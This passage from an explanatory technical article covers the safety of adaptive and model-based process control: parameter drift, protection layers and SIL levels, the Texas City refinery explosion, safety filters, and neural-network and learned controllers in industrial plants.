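where s stands for differentiation with respect to time. The first factor is a simple process with a gain of 2 and a time constant of one second. The second hardly affects slow changes but delays fast ones, and the designer's model leaves it out. The controller computes u = c·r − k·y from the setpoint r and the output y, and adjusts c and k until the output follows the setpoint as 3/(s + 3) would, with a time constant of a third of a second.

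According to the model, c = 1.5 and k = 1 are exactly right. They would also work on the real plant, which stays stable for every k up to about 17, so the designer could have fixed c and k at these values.

Adaptation can make this loop unstable, even if the setpoint stays at 2. Any gains with c − k = 0.5 hold the output there, such as c = 1.5 and k = 1, or c = 10.5 and k = 10. The trouble starts when the measured output contains a small oscillation, with an amplitude of 0.5 and a frequency of 16.1 radians per second. The adaptation rule raises k in proportion to the tracking error times the measured output. The oscillation is part of both factors, so it adds a positive average to their product, and k slowly rises. This is called parameter drift. Because c rises with k, the average output stays almost at its setpoint and the controller appears to be working, but the loop becomes unstable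 as k approaches 17.

Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, describes the counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms, then explains this and other failures and gives remedies for them. One of these failures is bursting, in which a loop that has been steady for a long time suddenly oscillates violently and then settles again.

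A burst can occur in the reactor if the software continually re-estimates the heater's effect b, giving more weight to recent data, and chooses a correction of −(0.9 − 0.5)/b so that half of each deviation remains after a minute. The true value of b, 0.5, gives the familiar −0.8. When the reactor rests at its target, the heating hardly changes, the older, informative data lose weight, and noise shifts the estimate. If the estimate drifts down to 0.1, the correction becomes −4. Each deviation is then multiplied by 0.9 − 0.5 × 4 = −1.1 every minute, so the temperature swings back and forth by growing amounts. The large swings provide excitation, which returns the estimate to about 0.5, and the reactor settles until the estimate drifts again. *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms* (Tsakalis, 1997) shows that a wide class of estimators can behave this way without sufficient excitation.

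Engineers can stop the estimator when the prediction error is no larger than the noise, or confine the estimate to a plausible range. For the reactor, a lower bound of 0.25 on b would limit the correction to −1.6, which is harmless. They can also keep adding a small test signal, though this reduces production somewhat.

Anderson also stresses that an identified model is valid only for a limited range of controllers. For the plant of Rohrs and colleagues, the simple model is excellent at k = 1 and useless at k = 17. If engineers make a large change to the controller based on a model that fitted well under the old one, they can therefore make the plant unstable. They have reason to change the controller in small steps and collect new data between them.

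Zhu and Patwardhan found a way to adapt that avoids the excitation problem. They observed that a continuous plant's response to its inputs often stays the same for a long time, while the disturbances change frequently. Their software therefore keeps the plant model fixed and continually refits only the disturbance model. This can't correct a wrong gain, but in simulated changes of crude oil with all gains wrong by 30%, it halved the peaks in the outputs.

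### Actions that steer and test

An adaptive controller normally chooses the best action for its current model, then updates the model with whatever data that action produces. In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, began publishing a theory of dual control, in which each action is chosen both to steer the plant and to learn about it.

Suppose the reactor's temperature, x, is 0 and should stay there for one more minute, then rise to 1. The heater's effect is either 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability, and disturbances are at most 0.1. A controller that doesn't try to learn the heater's effect leaves the heater alone in the first minute. In the second, it uses an input of 1.6, which minimizes the expected squared error. The temperature then ends up 0.6 degrees too low or 0.2 too high, an average squared error of 0.2.

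A dual controller applies u = 0.5 in the first minute. This moves the temperature by 0.125 or 0.375 degrees, and because disturbances can't bridge that difference, the controller then knows the heater's effect and can aim exactly at 1. The test costs an average squared error of 0.08 in the first minute and saves 0.2 in the second. (Both figures leave out the disturbances, which neither controller can avoid.)

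With more unknown parameters and a longer plan, the optimiser would have to account for every possible result of every test and the best reaction to each. This is feasible only for very small problems. Practical methods either use an approximate reward for informative actions or separate learning about the plant from controlling it, as a plant test does. If the plant has hard limits, it must also operate far enough inside them to leave room for the tests.

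### Two kinds of adaptive MPC

Robust adaptive MPC combines tube MPC with set-membership identification. The controller starts with a set of parameter values that contains the true ones, and a tube wide enough for all of them. Every minute it removes the values that are inconsistent with the latest measurement, then plans with a tube for those that remain. The set never grows, so any plan that was safe for the old set is also safe for the new one. The argument for recursive feasibility therefore still holds while the model changes. On the reactor, the upper limit for the plan would rise from 6.5 towards 8.5 as measurements came in.

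If the heater can drift, the controller must also widen the set every minute by the largest change possible in that time. If that change is 0.001, an hour without informative data adds 0.06 at each end, which is more than the whole error remaining after the three measurements above. The plan has to allow for this growth.

The starting set of models must be small enough that a safe plan exists before the controller has learned anything. Kohler (2026), in *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems*, tried two published robust adaptive controllers and found this requirement severely restrictive. One design failed on a simulated chain of ten masses, springs and dampers when the parameters were uncertain by just ±20%, because it requires a single measure of distance from the target that shrinks for every model in the set. The other failed on a simulated quadrotor drone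 at 6%.

Kohler's own controller drops the tube. At each step it plans as if its current estimate were exact, which theorists call certainty equivalence, and then corrects the estimate in proportion to the latest prediction error. For the reactor the rule is

b̂⁺ = b̂ + γ·u·(x⁺ − 0.9x − b̂u)

where b̂ is the estimated heater effect. To keep the correction stable, γu² must not exceed 1, so with inputs of up to 5 units γ can be 0.04. If the estimate is 0.5, the true effect 0.75 and the heating 4 units, the prediction is wrong by 1 degree and the estimate moves to 0.66. When the heating is zero, it doesn't move at all. The software also keeps the estimate within a known range.

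The limits on the state are soft. For each step, let e be the tracking error, q the amount by which the state exceeds its limits, w the disturbance, v the measurement noise and Δθ the change in the true parameters. Kohler proves that

Σ(e² + q²) ≤ C₁·Σ(w² + v² + |Δθ|) + C₂·(squared initial errors)

for some constants C₁ and C₂. If there are no disturbances or noise and the parameters stay constant, the total on the left is finite, so the violations must die out. The proof does not require the estimate to become correct, only the predictions, so it needs no excitation. But a total of 9 permits the reactor to be 3 degrees over its limit for one minute, or 1 degree over for nine.

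In the chain simulation, the true parameters differed from the initial estimate by 50%. The controller overshot and violated its limits in the first few steps, but the violations were negligible after that. Without adaptation, the accumulated squared violation was 698 times as large. In the quadrotor simulation, the parameters were wrong by a factor of two. The adaptive controller flew around the obstacles and hovered within about 4 millimetres of its target, while the version without adaptation became unstable. Kohler did not check whether the quadrotor satisfied the theorem's conditions, and neither the chain controller nor the quadrotor controller has been tested on hardware.

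| | Robust adaptive MPC | Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the model | Right, apart from the unknown parameters | Right, apart from the unknown parameters |
| Parameter error at the start | Within a known set, often a small one | Within a known set, which may be large if the plant is stable by itself |
| Disturbances | Never exceed a known bound | Bounded, and small if the plant is unstable |
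| Limits on the state | Hold at every step | May be exceeded, with a bound on the total |

Both methods would be vulnerable to unmodelled dynamics like those in the plant of Rohrs and colleagues. A robust design can treat such dynamics as a disturbance if engineers know a bound on their effect. Kohler acknowledges that unmodelled dynamics can destabilise adaptive controllers, but leaves to future work the analysis of one safeguard, a rule that ignores small errors. The certainty-equivalent controller is also most likely to exceed its limits at the start, when its model is worst.

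## What protects the plant when the controller is wrong too?

Every controller described so far can let the reactor exceed its limit, either because an error is larger than the controller's designers assumed or because the limit is soft. Plants that could explode or poison people therefore also have protection layers outside the controller. Most of these layers work without predictions, but their designers still have to estimate how fast a danger develops and how often each safeguard fails, and those estimates can be wrong.

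### From alarms to containment

Suppose the reactor's vessel can withstand 15 degrees above normal, while the controller's limit is 10. If the temperature passes 10 and keeps rising, an alarm sounds and an operator should stop the heating. If nobody does, a safety instrumented system stops it automatically, which engineers call a trip. This system has its own thermometer, computer and valve. If the pressure still rises, it pushes open a spring-loaded relief valve, which releases fluid to a flare or a tank. Containment walls and water sprays limit the harm once fluid has escaped. After that, the plant depends on its fire brigade and the public emergency services.

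An MPC controller that switches itself off is not a protection layer, because it leaves a hot reactor hot.

### Integrity levels

The process industry's standard for safety instrumented systems is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its requirements are in Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), which IEC (2026) still sells as the current edition, with a 2017 amendment. IEC 61511 is based on a more general standard, IEC 61508, which is under revision. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives an expected date of early 2027 for the new edition.

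A failure of the ordinary controller soon shows, because the temperature goes wrong. A trip may have nothing to do for years, so a stuck valve can go unnoticed until somebody tests it or needs it. The standard therefore grades each trip by the average probability that it fails when the plant needs it:

| Safety integrity level (SIL) | Probability of failure on demand | Factor by which the trip reduces the risk |
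|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

For a single device, the probability of failing when needed is roughly half the rate of dangerous failures multiplied by the time between tests. If a trip fails unnoticed once in 100 years on average and technicians test it every year, the probability is 0.005, which is within SIL 2. If they test it only every four years, the probability rises to 0.02, and the trip drops to SIL 1.

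### How much credit ordinary control can claim

The ordinary control system can also protect the plant, but the IEC standard limits its credited risk reduction to a factor of 10 unless engineers design and manage it to the same standard as a safety system. Ed Marszal, a consultant on the American committee for the standard, explains this limit in a Kenexis podcast using a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. A trip shuts off the fuel, but restarting the furnace is slow and expensive. Many companies therefore delay the trip and first have the control system turn the flame down to a minimum, since the tubes usually survive for minutes or longer without flow.

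Turning down the flame and sounding an alarm for hot tubes can each count as a protection layer that reduces risk by a factor of 10. Both use the control system's computer, and the standard allows two such layers only if something other than the control loop, such as a failed pump, caused the low flow. If the control loop caused it, only one may count. Marszal would usually count the alarm, because turning down the flame depends on the flow meter that may have just failed.

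A standby control computer shares firmware and other parts with the main one and takes over only if the system detects that the main one has failed, so it doesn't protect the plant independently of the control system.

### Multiplying the layers

Engineers combine these figures in a layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous sequence starts, then multiply by each layer's probability of failure. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, a layer counts only if it is designed for the hazard, is independent of the cause and of the other layers, reduces the risk at least tenfold, and can be checked.

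Suppose the cooler on the reactor's feed fails once in ten years, and the hot feed would then overheat the vessel. The control system cuts the heating automatically, but fails to do so one time in ten. The alarm, including the operator's response, also fails one time in ten, and the trip one time in a hundred. The expected number of accidents per year is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵

That is one accident every 100,000 years for each hazard, so a company with a thousand such hazards should expect one about once a century.

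The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the automatic cutback and the alarm use the same thermometer, which accounts for half of each layer's failures. The probability that both layers fail is then about 0.05 instead of 0.01, since a broken thermometer disables both. Engineers usually count the two as one layer, which raises the estimate to 10⁻⁴ a year. The thousand hazards would then produce an accident every ten years.

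Separate equipment can also fail together, which engineers call common-cause failure. Two flow meters in the same dirty liquid may clog in the same month. IEC points out that the test schedule also affects the chance that two layers are failed at once. Suppose the chance that a layer has failed grows steadily from zero just after a test to 0.2 just before the next one, averaging 0.1. If technicians test two such layers on the same day, both are most likely to have failed at the same time, just before the next test, and the average probability that both have failed is 0.013. If they test them half an interval apart, it is 0.008.

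### How the tower at Texas City overfilled

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators restarting a distillation tower after maintenance unknowingly filled it to the top with flammable liquid. The tower was 52 metres tall, but its level instrument covered only a 1.5-metre range near the bottom.

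During the night shift, an operator filled the tower until the instrument showed 99%. The next morning the feed resumed, but the valve at the bottom stayed closed because of a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full. For about three hours, liquid flowed in and almost none flowed out.

| Time | Instrument reading | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| Night shift | 99% | 4 m |
| 11:16 | 93% | 20 m |
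| 11:50 | 88% | 30 m |
| 12:42 | 80% | 43 m |
| 13:04 | 78% | 48 m |

The instrument contained a displacer, a body that the liquid partly holds up. Buoyancy increases as the liquid around the displacer gets deeper, and the instrument converts this force into a level using an assumed density. The data sheet gave the wrong density, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concludes that the instrument was probably miscalibrated as a result. Once the liquid had covered the displacer completely, the reading depended only on density. As the furnace heated the liquid, its density fell, and so did the reading. With the right density for hot liquid, the reading would have stayed at the top of the scale, although it still couldn't have shown how far above the range the liquid was.

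Even this simple measurement relied on a model, and one of the model's parameters was wrong. The board operator, who ran the unit from the control room, expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false reading looked normal.

Other safeguards could have revealed the error. An alarm connected to the same instrument had sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on, but operators routinely filled the tower past that point during startups. A separate high-level switch never sounded because its parts were worn and misaligned, and the operator took its silence as confirmation that the level was falling. A sight glass, through which workers could have seen the liquid, had been too dirty to use for years.

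These devices were separate on paper, but all were poorly maintained. Supervisors had postponed repairing the level instrument until after the startup, and one had told technicians to stop checking the critical alarms because there was no time. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board attributes the disaster to failings at every level of BP, including years of cost-cutting. Most of the unit's 19 startups in five years had produced high levels in the tower. If a high level is the initiating event, it happened about twice a year or more, not once in ten years.

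A safety review had cited the level instrument and its alarm as reasons overfilling was not a credible danger. But neither was on the refinery's list of critical instruments, and no automatic trip stopped the feed at a high level. Even if the instruments had worked, the plant would have depended on operators following procedures, which an industry ranking cited in the investigation places among the least reliable safeguards.

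A very simple model, inflow minus outflow, could have helped here. The feed ran at about 20,000 barrels a day, which added roughly 400,000 litres in three hours, or two thirds of the tower's volume. A faulty flow meter showed about a fifth of that leaving, but the rest would still have filled more than half the tower. The control system didn't calculate this balance, and it displayed the inflow and outflow on different screens.

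At 13:14 the liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower, and its weight raised the pressure at the relief valves, 45 metres below. The three valves opened for six minutes, as designed, and released almost 200,000 litres. But they discharged into a drum that was too small for that much liquid and vented through an open stack instead of a flare. Liquid shot out of the stack and evaporated, and the vapour ignited, probably at an idling truck. Everyone who died was in or near office trailers, some as close as 37 metres to the drum.

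### An attack on the safety system

The failure probabilities in a layer calculation account for worn parts and human mistakes, but not deliberate attacks. According to a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East in June and August 2017. They had written it for one controller model running a particular firmware version. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

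The malware let the attackers reprogram the controllers, so a trip might fail when needed. But some controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, and people investigating the shutdown discovered the attack.

If attackers control both the reactor's control system and its safety system, they can disable the cutback, the alarm and the trip together. They can also turn up the heating, so the once-in-ten-years estimate no longer applies. A spring-loaded relief valve would still open, because it has no software. The 2016 edition requires safety systems to withstand the security risks engineers have identified, but allows safety systems to exchange information with the control system if this doesn't compromise safety.

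### Supervisors that use a model

A trip intervenes late and stops production. Control researchers have developed supervisors that intervene earlier and often more gently, but these supervisors need a model and an error bound. For the reactor, we again assume that |w| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 5 and x ≤ 10.

Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the plant, while a simple, well-tested one stands by. Engineers calculate a recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the plant within its limits. A supervisor switches to the simple controller before the plant can leave that region. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller uses control laws from the older 747.

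For the reactor, the backup can be full cooling. From 10 degrees it brings the temperature to at most 7.5 a minute later, so every temperature up to 10 is recoverable. But a supervisor that checks only the current temperature, x, must allow for the complex controller applying full heating next, which is the worst case. The next temperature could then be as high as 0.9x + 2.5 + 1. To keep that from exceeding 10, the supervisor has to switch to the backup at about 7.2 degrees, which prevents the complex controller from ever running the reactor at its most profitable temperature.

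A safety filter avoids some of this caution by checking each proposed action and replacing it if it could lead to an unsafe state. One way to build such a filter is with a control barrier function, which Aaron Ames and colleagues applied to adaptive cruise control, among other problems. The function h(x) measures how far the plant is from its limit, and is zero at the limit. For the reactor it is simply 10 − x. In a version for controllers that act at fixed intervals, the filter requires

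h(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)

for every permitted error, where γ is between 0 and 1. The distance to the limit may therefore shrink by at most a fraction γ per step. Suppose the reactor is at 9 degrees, γ is 0.5 and the controller proposes u = 3. The next temperature must stay at or below 9.5 in the worst case, so 8.1 + 0.5u + 1 ≤ 9.5. The filter applies the permitted input closest to the proposal, which is 0.8.

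The hard part is finding a function for which a permitted action always exists. For a robot driving towards a wall, the function has to subtract the braking distance from the distance to the wall. At 4 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so at 3 metres it can no longer avoid the wall by braking. For a plant with many states and nonlinear behaviour, nobody may know a suitable function.

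Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger's predictive safety filter calculates a backup plan at every step. Like MPC, it solves an optimisation problem over future actions, but it minimises the change to the proposed action rather than maximising profit. The resulting action must be followed by a plan that stays within tightened limits and ends in a region known to be safe. If the optimiser finds no such plan, the filter continues with the last one it found. In their version for learning controllers, the model comes from data and the error bound holds only with a chosen probability, so the safety guarantee is also probabilistic.

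At 9 degrees, this filter would reduce the reactor's heating from 3 to 1.8, because the planned temperature one minute ahead may be at most 9. Predicting further ahead makes no difference here, since full cooling works within a minute. If the heat took an extra minute to reach the thermometer, a filter that predicted only one minute ahead would react too late.

| Supervisor | When it intervenes | What it does | What engineers must know | Heating at 9 degrees, if the controller proposes 3 |
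|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex, watching only the temperature | Before the plant can leave the recovery region | Hands over to a simple controller | A recovery region and an error bound | −5 |
| Control barrier function, γ = 0.5 | When the distance to the limit could shrink too fast | Applies the nearest permitted action | A valid function h and an error bound | 0.8 |
| Predictive safety filter | When no safe plan would follow the action | Makes the smallest sufficient change, or follows its last plan | A model, an error bound and a safe final region | 1.8 |
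| Trip at 10.3 degrees | When its own thermometer passes 10.3 | Stops the heating and cools fully | The fastest credible rise in temperature | 3 |

If the error is 2 degrees instead of 1, the predictive filter's choice of 1.8 takes the reactor to 11 degrees, over its limit. The other two supervisors can fail in the same way. If the filter and the controller share a model, the same mistake can affect both, just as one broken thermometer can disable two layers. Under the standard, a filter that runs in the ordinary control system could be credited with reducing risk by a factor of 10 at most, however good its proof. A trip with its own thermometer would still detect the 11 degrees.

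### What a trip needs

The plant must have an instrument that can measure the danger, and it should not be the one the controller uses. If the controller and the trip share a thermometer that reads four degrees low, a trip set at 10.3 degrees acts only when the true temperature reaches 14.3. At Texas City, a pressure gauge at the bottom of the tower could have shown that the liquid was rising, but the tower had none for that purpose.

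IEC also requires each trip to bring the process to a safe state before the hazard can occur, and engineers need some knowledge of the plant's dynamics to ensure this. Suppose the trip checks the reactor's temperature once a minute, the heater is stuck at full power and the error is 1 degree. If the temperature is just below the trip point T, it rises to 0.9T + 3.5 before the next check. To keep it below the vessel's limit of 15, T can be as high as 12.7 if the cooling takes effect immediately. If the valve takes a minute to respond, the temperature keeps rising for another minute, so T must be 10.3 or lower. With a valve that takes two minutes, T would have to be about 7.5. The reactor could then no longer run near 10 degrees, so the engineers would need a faster valve or a different safeguard.

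This calculation still uses a model, but only to find the fastest credible temperature rise. The trip point doesn't change if the model is wrong about how the temperature behaves at lower heating or about which operation is most profitable.

Finally, the plant must have a safe state to go to. The reactor cools by itself when the heating stops, and the safety system normally has to hold it in that state until somebody resets it. Some chemical reactions keep producing heat after the feed stops, so shutting down must include cooling that still works in an emergency. An aircraft in flight can't stop, so its backup has to be another controller.

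Reaching the safe state can itself be dangerous. Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, found in 15 years of records that incidents were ten times more likely during startups than in normal operation, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. Every false trip leads to another startup, so engineers must specify how many false trips they will accept. They must also look for shutdowns that are safe one at a time but dangerous together, such as when several units release gas to the same flare.

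## What happened when process plants used neural-network models?

Process plants have used neural networks in their controllers since the 1990s, most often in polymer production. A polymer plant may change products every few days, and some of its gains vary tenfold or more over its operating range. A linear model is accurate only near one operating point, while a neural network can learn the whole range from data. But both vendors discussed here limited how far the controller could rely on the network.

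### Gain bounds and a confidence index

*Neural Network Based Model Predictive Control*, by Piche, Keeler and colleagues, describes Process Perfecter, a product sold by their company, Pavilion Technologies. Plants have years of operating records that cover all their products, but usually have plant tests from only one operating region. Pavilion therefore split the model in two. A neural network, trained on the records, predicts where each output will settle for given inputs. A simple linear equation, usually fitted to plant tests, describes how the output moves to that value.

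For the reactor, the linear equation would supply the 0.9 in x⁺ = 0.9x + bu, and the network would supply the gain. Since b is a tenth of the gain, it would be 0.5 where the gain is 5 and 0.3 where the gain is 3. When the setpoint changes, the software calculates the inputs at the new resting point and interpolates between the network's gains at the old and new points. If the gain falls from 5 at u = 0 to 3 at u = 2, the controller uses 4 at u = 1. This keeps the optimisation fast, but Qin and Badgwell point out that the model can't represent a plant that responds faster in one direction than in the other.

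Users can also set bounds on both gains. Piche and colleagues write that the bounds helped the product win acceptance, because engineers used to linear models could decide how much nonlinearity to allow. The bounds also guard against misleading records. A network trained on records of the reactor under feedback would learn the false gain of −1.25, but with bounds of 3 and 7, the controller would use 3.

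Chevron used the controller on a Texas polyethylene reactor with seven inputs and five outputs. Pavilion built the model from knowledge of the process and two years of records, without step tests. According to Piche and colleagues, the variance of the main quality measure halved, product changes took half as long, and unscheduled shutdowns stopped. They don't say how many shutdowns there had been.

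Aspen Technology's product, Aspen Target, started from a complete linear model and added a neural network for what the linear part missed:

y = Cx + Du + N(x, u)

Outside the range of its training data, the slope of a typical network (N here) falls to zero, so the model would predict that further changes in the input have no effect. Aspen Target therefore calculated a confidence index while it ran. If the index showed the network's prediction was unreliable, the software gradually turned N off and left only the linear part. This removes the network's error but not the linear model's, which may be large so far from the usual operating points.

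These products remained a small part of the market. The vendors in Qin and Badgwell's survey reported 93 nonlinear applications, compared with more than 4,500 linear ones. Only 49 of the 93 came from the two companies with neural models, Pavilion (43) and Aspen (6). The other 44 used physical equations or polynomials.

### A good fit with the wrong gain

In *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network*, Turner and Guiver give ten reasons never to use neural networks in a control system that directly affects a plant. Both worked for AspenTech, Pavilion's competitor, and were promoting a replacement, although Aspen Target also used a neural network. Their main objection is that training makes a network match the outputs, while a controller depends on the gains.

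A network with just two hidden units is enough to show the difference. Suppose the reactor makes four products, with heating of −2, −1, 1 and 2 units, and settles at −10, −5, 5 and 10 degrees. The true gain is 5 everywhere. Training could produce the network

y = 17.9·tanh(0.7u) − 5.85·tanh(3u)

which matches all four temperatures to within 0.01 degrees.

| Heating u | Real temperature | Network's prediction | Network's gain (true value 5) |
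|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −5.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.65 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.73 | 7.9 |
| 1 (in the data) | 5.0 | 5.00 | 7.8 |
| 2 (in the data) | 10.0 | 10.00 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 25.0 | 12.0 | 0.05 |

At u = 0 the network's gain has the right size but the wrong sign. A fifth record there would not reveal the error, because the network correctly predicts 0 degrees. If the setpoint rises to 1 degree, a controller that uses this gain cools the reactor by 1 degree, and feedback then drives the temperature further from the setpoint. Just above u = 0.2 the network's gain is zero, so the calculated move is infinite. At full heating the network underestimates the temperature by 13 degrees.

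Pavilion's bounds would help here. With a lower bound of 3 on the model's gain, the first move would take the reactor to 1.67 degrees instead of 1, and the bias update would then bring it to the setpoint in shrinking swings. But Turner and Guiver object that bounds on individual gains are not enough when there are several inputs. In the earlier two-input example, bounds of 0.9 and 1.1 would have allowed both the model's gain of 1.02 and the true gain of 0.98, a difference that reversed the effect of the optimiser's moves. They also criticise a training method that penalises wrong gains, because it checks the gains only at a small sample of points.

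A controller can hardly avoid relying on predictions for conditions missing from the plant data. Suppose the reactor's feed has always been cold when the heating was high. The records then contain no case of high heating with a warm feed, but the optimiser must predict that case when it evaluates more heating on a warm day. Pavilion knew about the problem. Martin's *Designing Neural Network Gain Models That Extrapolate for NMPC* says that failure to extrapolate has historically been the best-known drawback of neural models, and proposes starting from physical equations and using a network to modify them.

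Turner and Guiver's own solution, the bounded derivative network, is the integral of an ordinary network. The integral of tanh x is log(cosh x), so their basic building block is a function such as

y = log(cosh x) + 1.1x

Its slope, tanh x + 1.1, always lies between 0.1 and 2.1 because tanh x lies between −1 and 1. In a larger network, the weights determine the limits on each gain, and the software can enforce those limits during training. The reactor model, 5u + 2·log(cosh u), has a gain between 3 and 7 at every heating level, including levels missing from the records. Far from the data, the gain approaches a constant, so the model extrapolates in a straight line.

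The guarantee applies to the model, and engineers still have to choose the right bounds. If a plant's gain changes sign, as it can with yield, a model whose bounds rule this out will be wrong beyond that point. Turner and Guiver also claim that their model is always invertible. With several inputs and outputs, bounds on the individual gains ensure this only if they are narrow enough to keep the determinant of the gain matrix away from zero.

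The paper reports more than 30 polymer applications. The operator of a German polyethylene plant credits the controller with faster product changes and less off-specification material, but the paper gives no measurements from the plant. It also cites no accident caused by a neural controller. Its argument against ordinary networks is based on their mathematics and on examples of implausible gain curves.

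### Later deployments

Since 2018, companies have published accounts of learned controllers in data centres, commercial buildings and a chemical plant. Gamble and Gao (2018) cover data centres in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*; Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) cover commercial buildings in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*; and two Yokogawa press releases (2022, 2023) cover the chemical plant.

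| | Google's data centres | Two commercial buildings | JSR's distillation column |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software controlled | Cooling equipment | Temperatures, flows and pumps of the plant that chills water for cooling | Valves that operators had adjusted by hand |
| What limited its actions | Operators' constraints, checked in the cloud and again on site, and a narrowed operating range | 59 limits on actions, 24 on predicted measurements, and checks by the building's own system | Existing interlocks and other safety functions |
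| What took over on failure | Rules in the on-site control system | The existing rule-based controller | Planned responses, which Yokogawa doesn't describe |
| What the companies measured | Cooling about 30% more efficient than before | 9% and 13% less energy | 40% less steam and CO₂ than with manual control |

Google's system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the software discards actions whose predicted outcomes are too uncertain. The improvement grew from 12% at the launch of automatic control to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao write that they gave up some savings by restricting the operating range for safety. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the system as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, in which software learns a control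 rule from rewards, though people often cite it as a success of that method. No public primary source establishes that it was more than predictive control.

For the commercial buildings, Google and its sister company DeepMind worked with Trane, which supplies building controls. Every five minutes, the software generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings within all 59 action limits. Ten neural networks predict the energy use and the 24 measurements that have limits for each combination. The software adds the standard deviation of the ten predictions to their mean and discards any combination for which the sum exceeds a limit. If the limit for a water temperature is 45°F, for example, a combination with a mean of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.5°F fails because the sum is 45.1°F. The software usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding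 a similar penalty for disagreement among the networks, but 5% of the time it tries another promising one to collect more informative data.

This resembles constraint tightening, but the margin does not bound the prediction error, because all ten networks were trained on the same records and can make the same wrong prediction. Luo and colleagues therefore guarantee only that actions stay within their limits. Measurements also stay within their limits if the predictions are correct.

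The early networks had the fault Turner and Guiver described. They fitted the records well, but their predictions often didn't depend on the actions at all, which means the gain was zero. The old controller followed fixed rules and had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict energy use from the weather and the cooling load alone. The usual measure of prediction error didn't reveal the problem. Luo and colleagues found it by changing one setting at a time in the model, such as raising a chiller's temperature by half a degree, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

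They ended up with a few dozen such expected effects, and a model's combined score on tests of these effects became the main criterion for deploying it. To help the models pass, they limited each prediction to a few relevant inputs, even where this increased the ordinary prediction error. They also trained the networks only on data from days when the new software had been in control. The old controller had produced about ten times as much data, but with too little variation in the settings.

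A set of rules, rather than the network, decided when to change the number of running chillers. That decision requires looking two hours ahead, because chillers shouldn't switch on and off more often than that. The building returned to its old controller if the software broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, and Trane then had to switch the software back on by hand. Conflicting limits sometimes left no permitted action, and the engineers had to work out which limits were necessary.

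The trials lasted three months at each site, with the old and new controllers running on alternate days. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and cooling load, and left out the first two hours after each handover. The new controller stayed within the measurement limits about as often as the old one, and both violated some limits that were too tight. The new controller saved the least energy in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment was close to its capacity and there were few other ways to run it.

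The software also learned to compensate for a faulty sensor. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the thermometer in the main pipe, so the software set the chiller to 47°F to reach the 45°F limit in the pipe. That is the right response if the main thermometer is correct. If the main thermometer reads too low, the water will be too warm, which in these buildings mainly makes the rooms less comfortable.

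A mistake could have worse consequences at the chemical plant in Japan, which belonged to JSR and later to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa's software controlled the liquid level in a distillation column while using as much waste heat as possible. The software uses reinforcement learning, but its algorithm's name refers to kernel functions and Yokogawa never calls it a neural network, so the trial is evidence about learned control in general. The software learned in a simulator built from the plant's design data. Engineers then checked its decisions against live data and past records, including how it would have handled past problems, and experienced operators judged its instructions. It began controlling the valves only after these checks, and did so for 35 days in early 2022.

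The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown and lasted almost a year in all. ENEOS Materials then adopted the software permanently. The same control model still worked after modifications to the plant and through outside temperatures that varied by about 40°C. The 40% saving is relative to the steam that operators had previously used to hold the liquid level, so it doesn't show how the software would compare with a well-tuned MPC controller. Yokogawa says, however, that conventional control methods could not handle this part of the plant.

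### Why energy savings say little about safety

Yokogawa reports that it observed no problems during the trial and that safety improved because operators no longer had to set the valves by hand. Fewer manual inputs may well prevent mistakes, but the company gives no accident or near-miss figures. A year without an accident is also weak evidence of safety. A controller that caused an accident once every ten years on average would have about a 90% chance of getting through a year without one, and a controller that caused three a year would still have a 5% chance. The layer calculation for the reactor aimed for one accident in 100,000 years, a rate that no trial can confirm directly.

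Energy use, by contrast, can be measured every five minutes, so a few months are enough to detect a 10% saving. Counts of more frequent events, such as an interlock acting or the old controller having to take over, could provide some evidence about safety, but none of these accounts includes them. If nothing went wrong, the interlocks, the operators and the narrowed operating range contributed to that along with the learned controller. As of March 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still described the evidence from commercial buildings as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

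### Guidance on AI in safety functions

Standards bodies distinguish between a learned controller that works under conventional protection and a learned model that is itself part of the protection. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers both, as well as the use of AI to design safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Class I can meet existing functional safety standards. Class II can't meet them fully, but additional methods can compensate. For Class III, no known methods are sufficient. The report also grades uses by how directly the AI affects safety, so a network that isn't acceptable for triggering an automatic shutdown may still be acceptable for advising operators.

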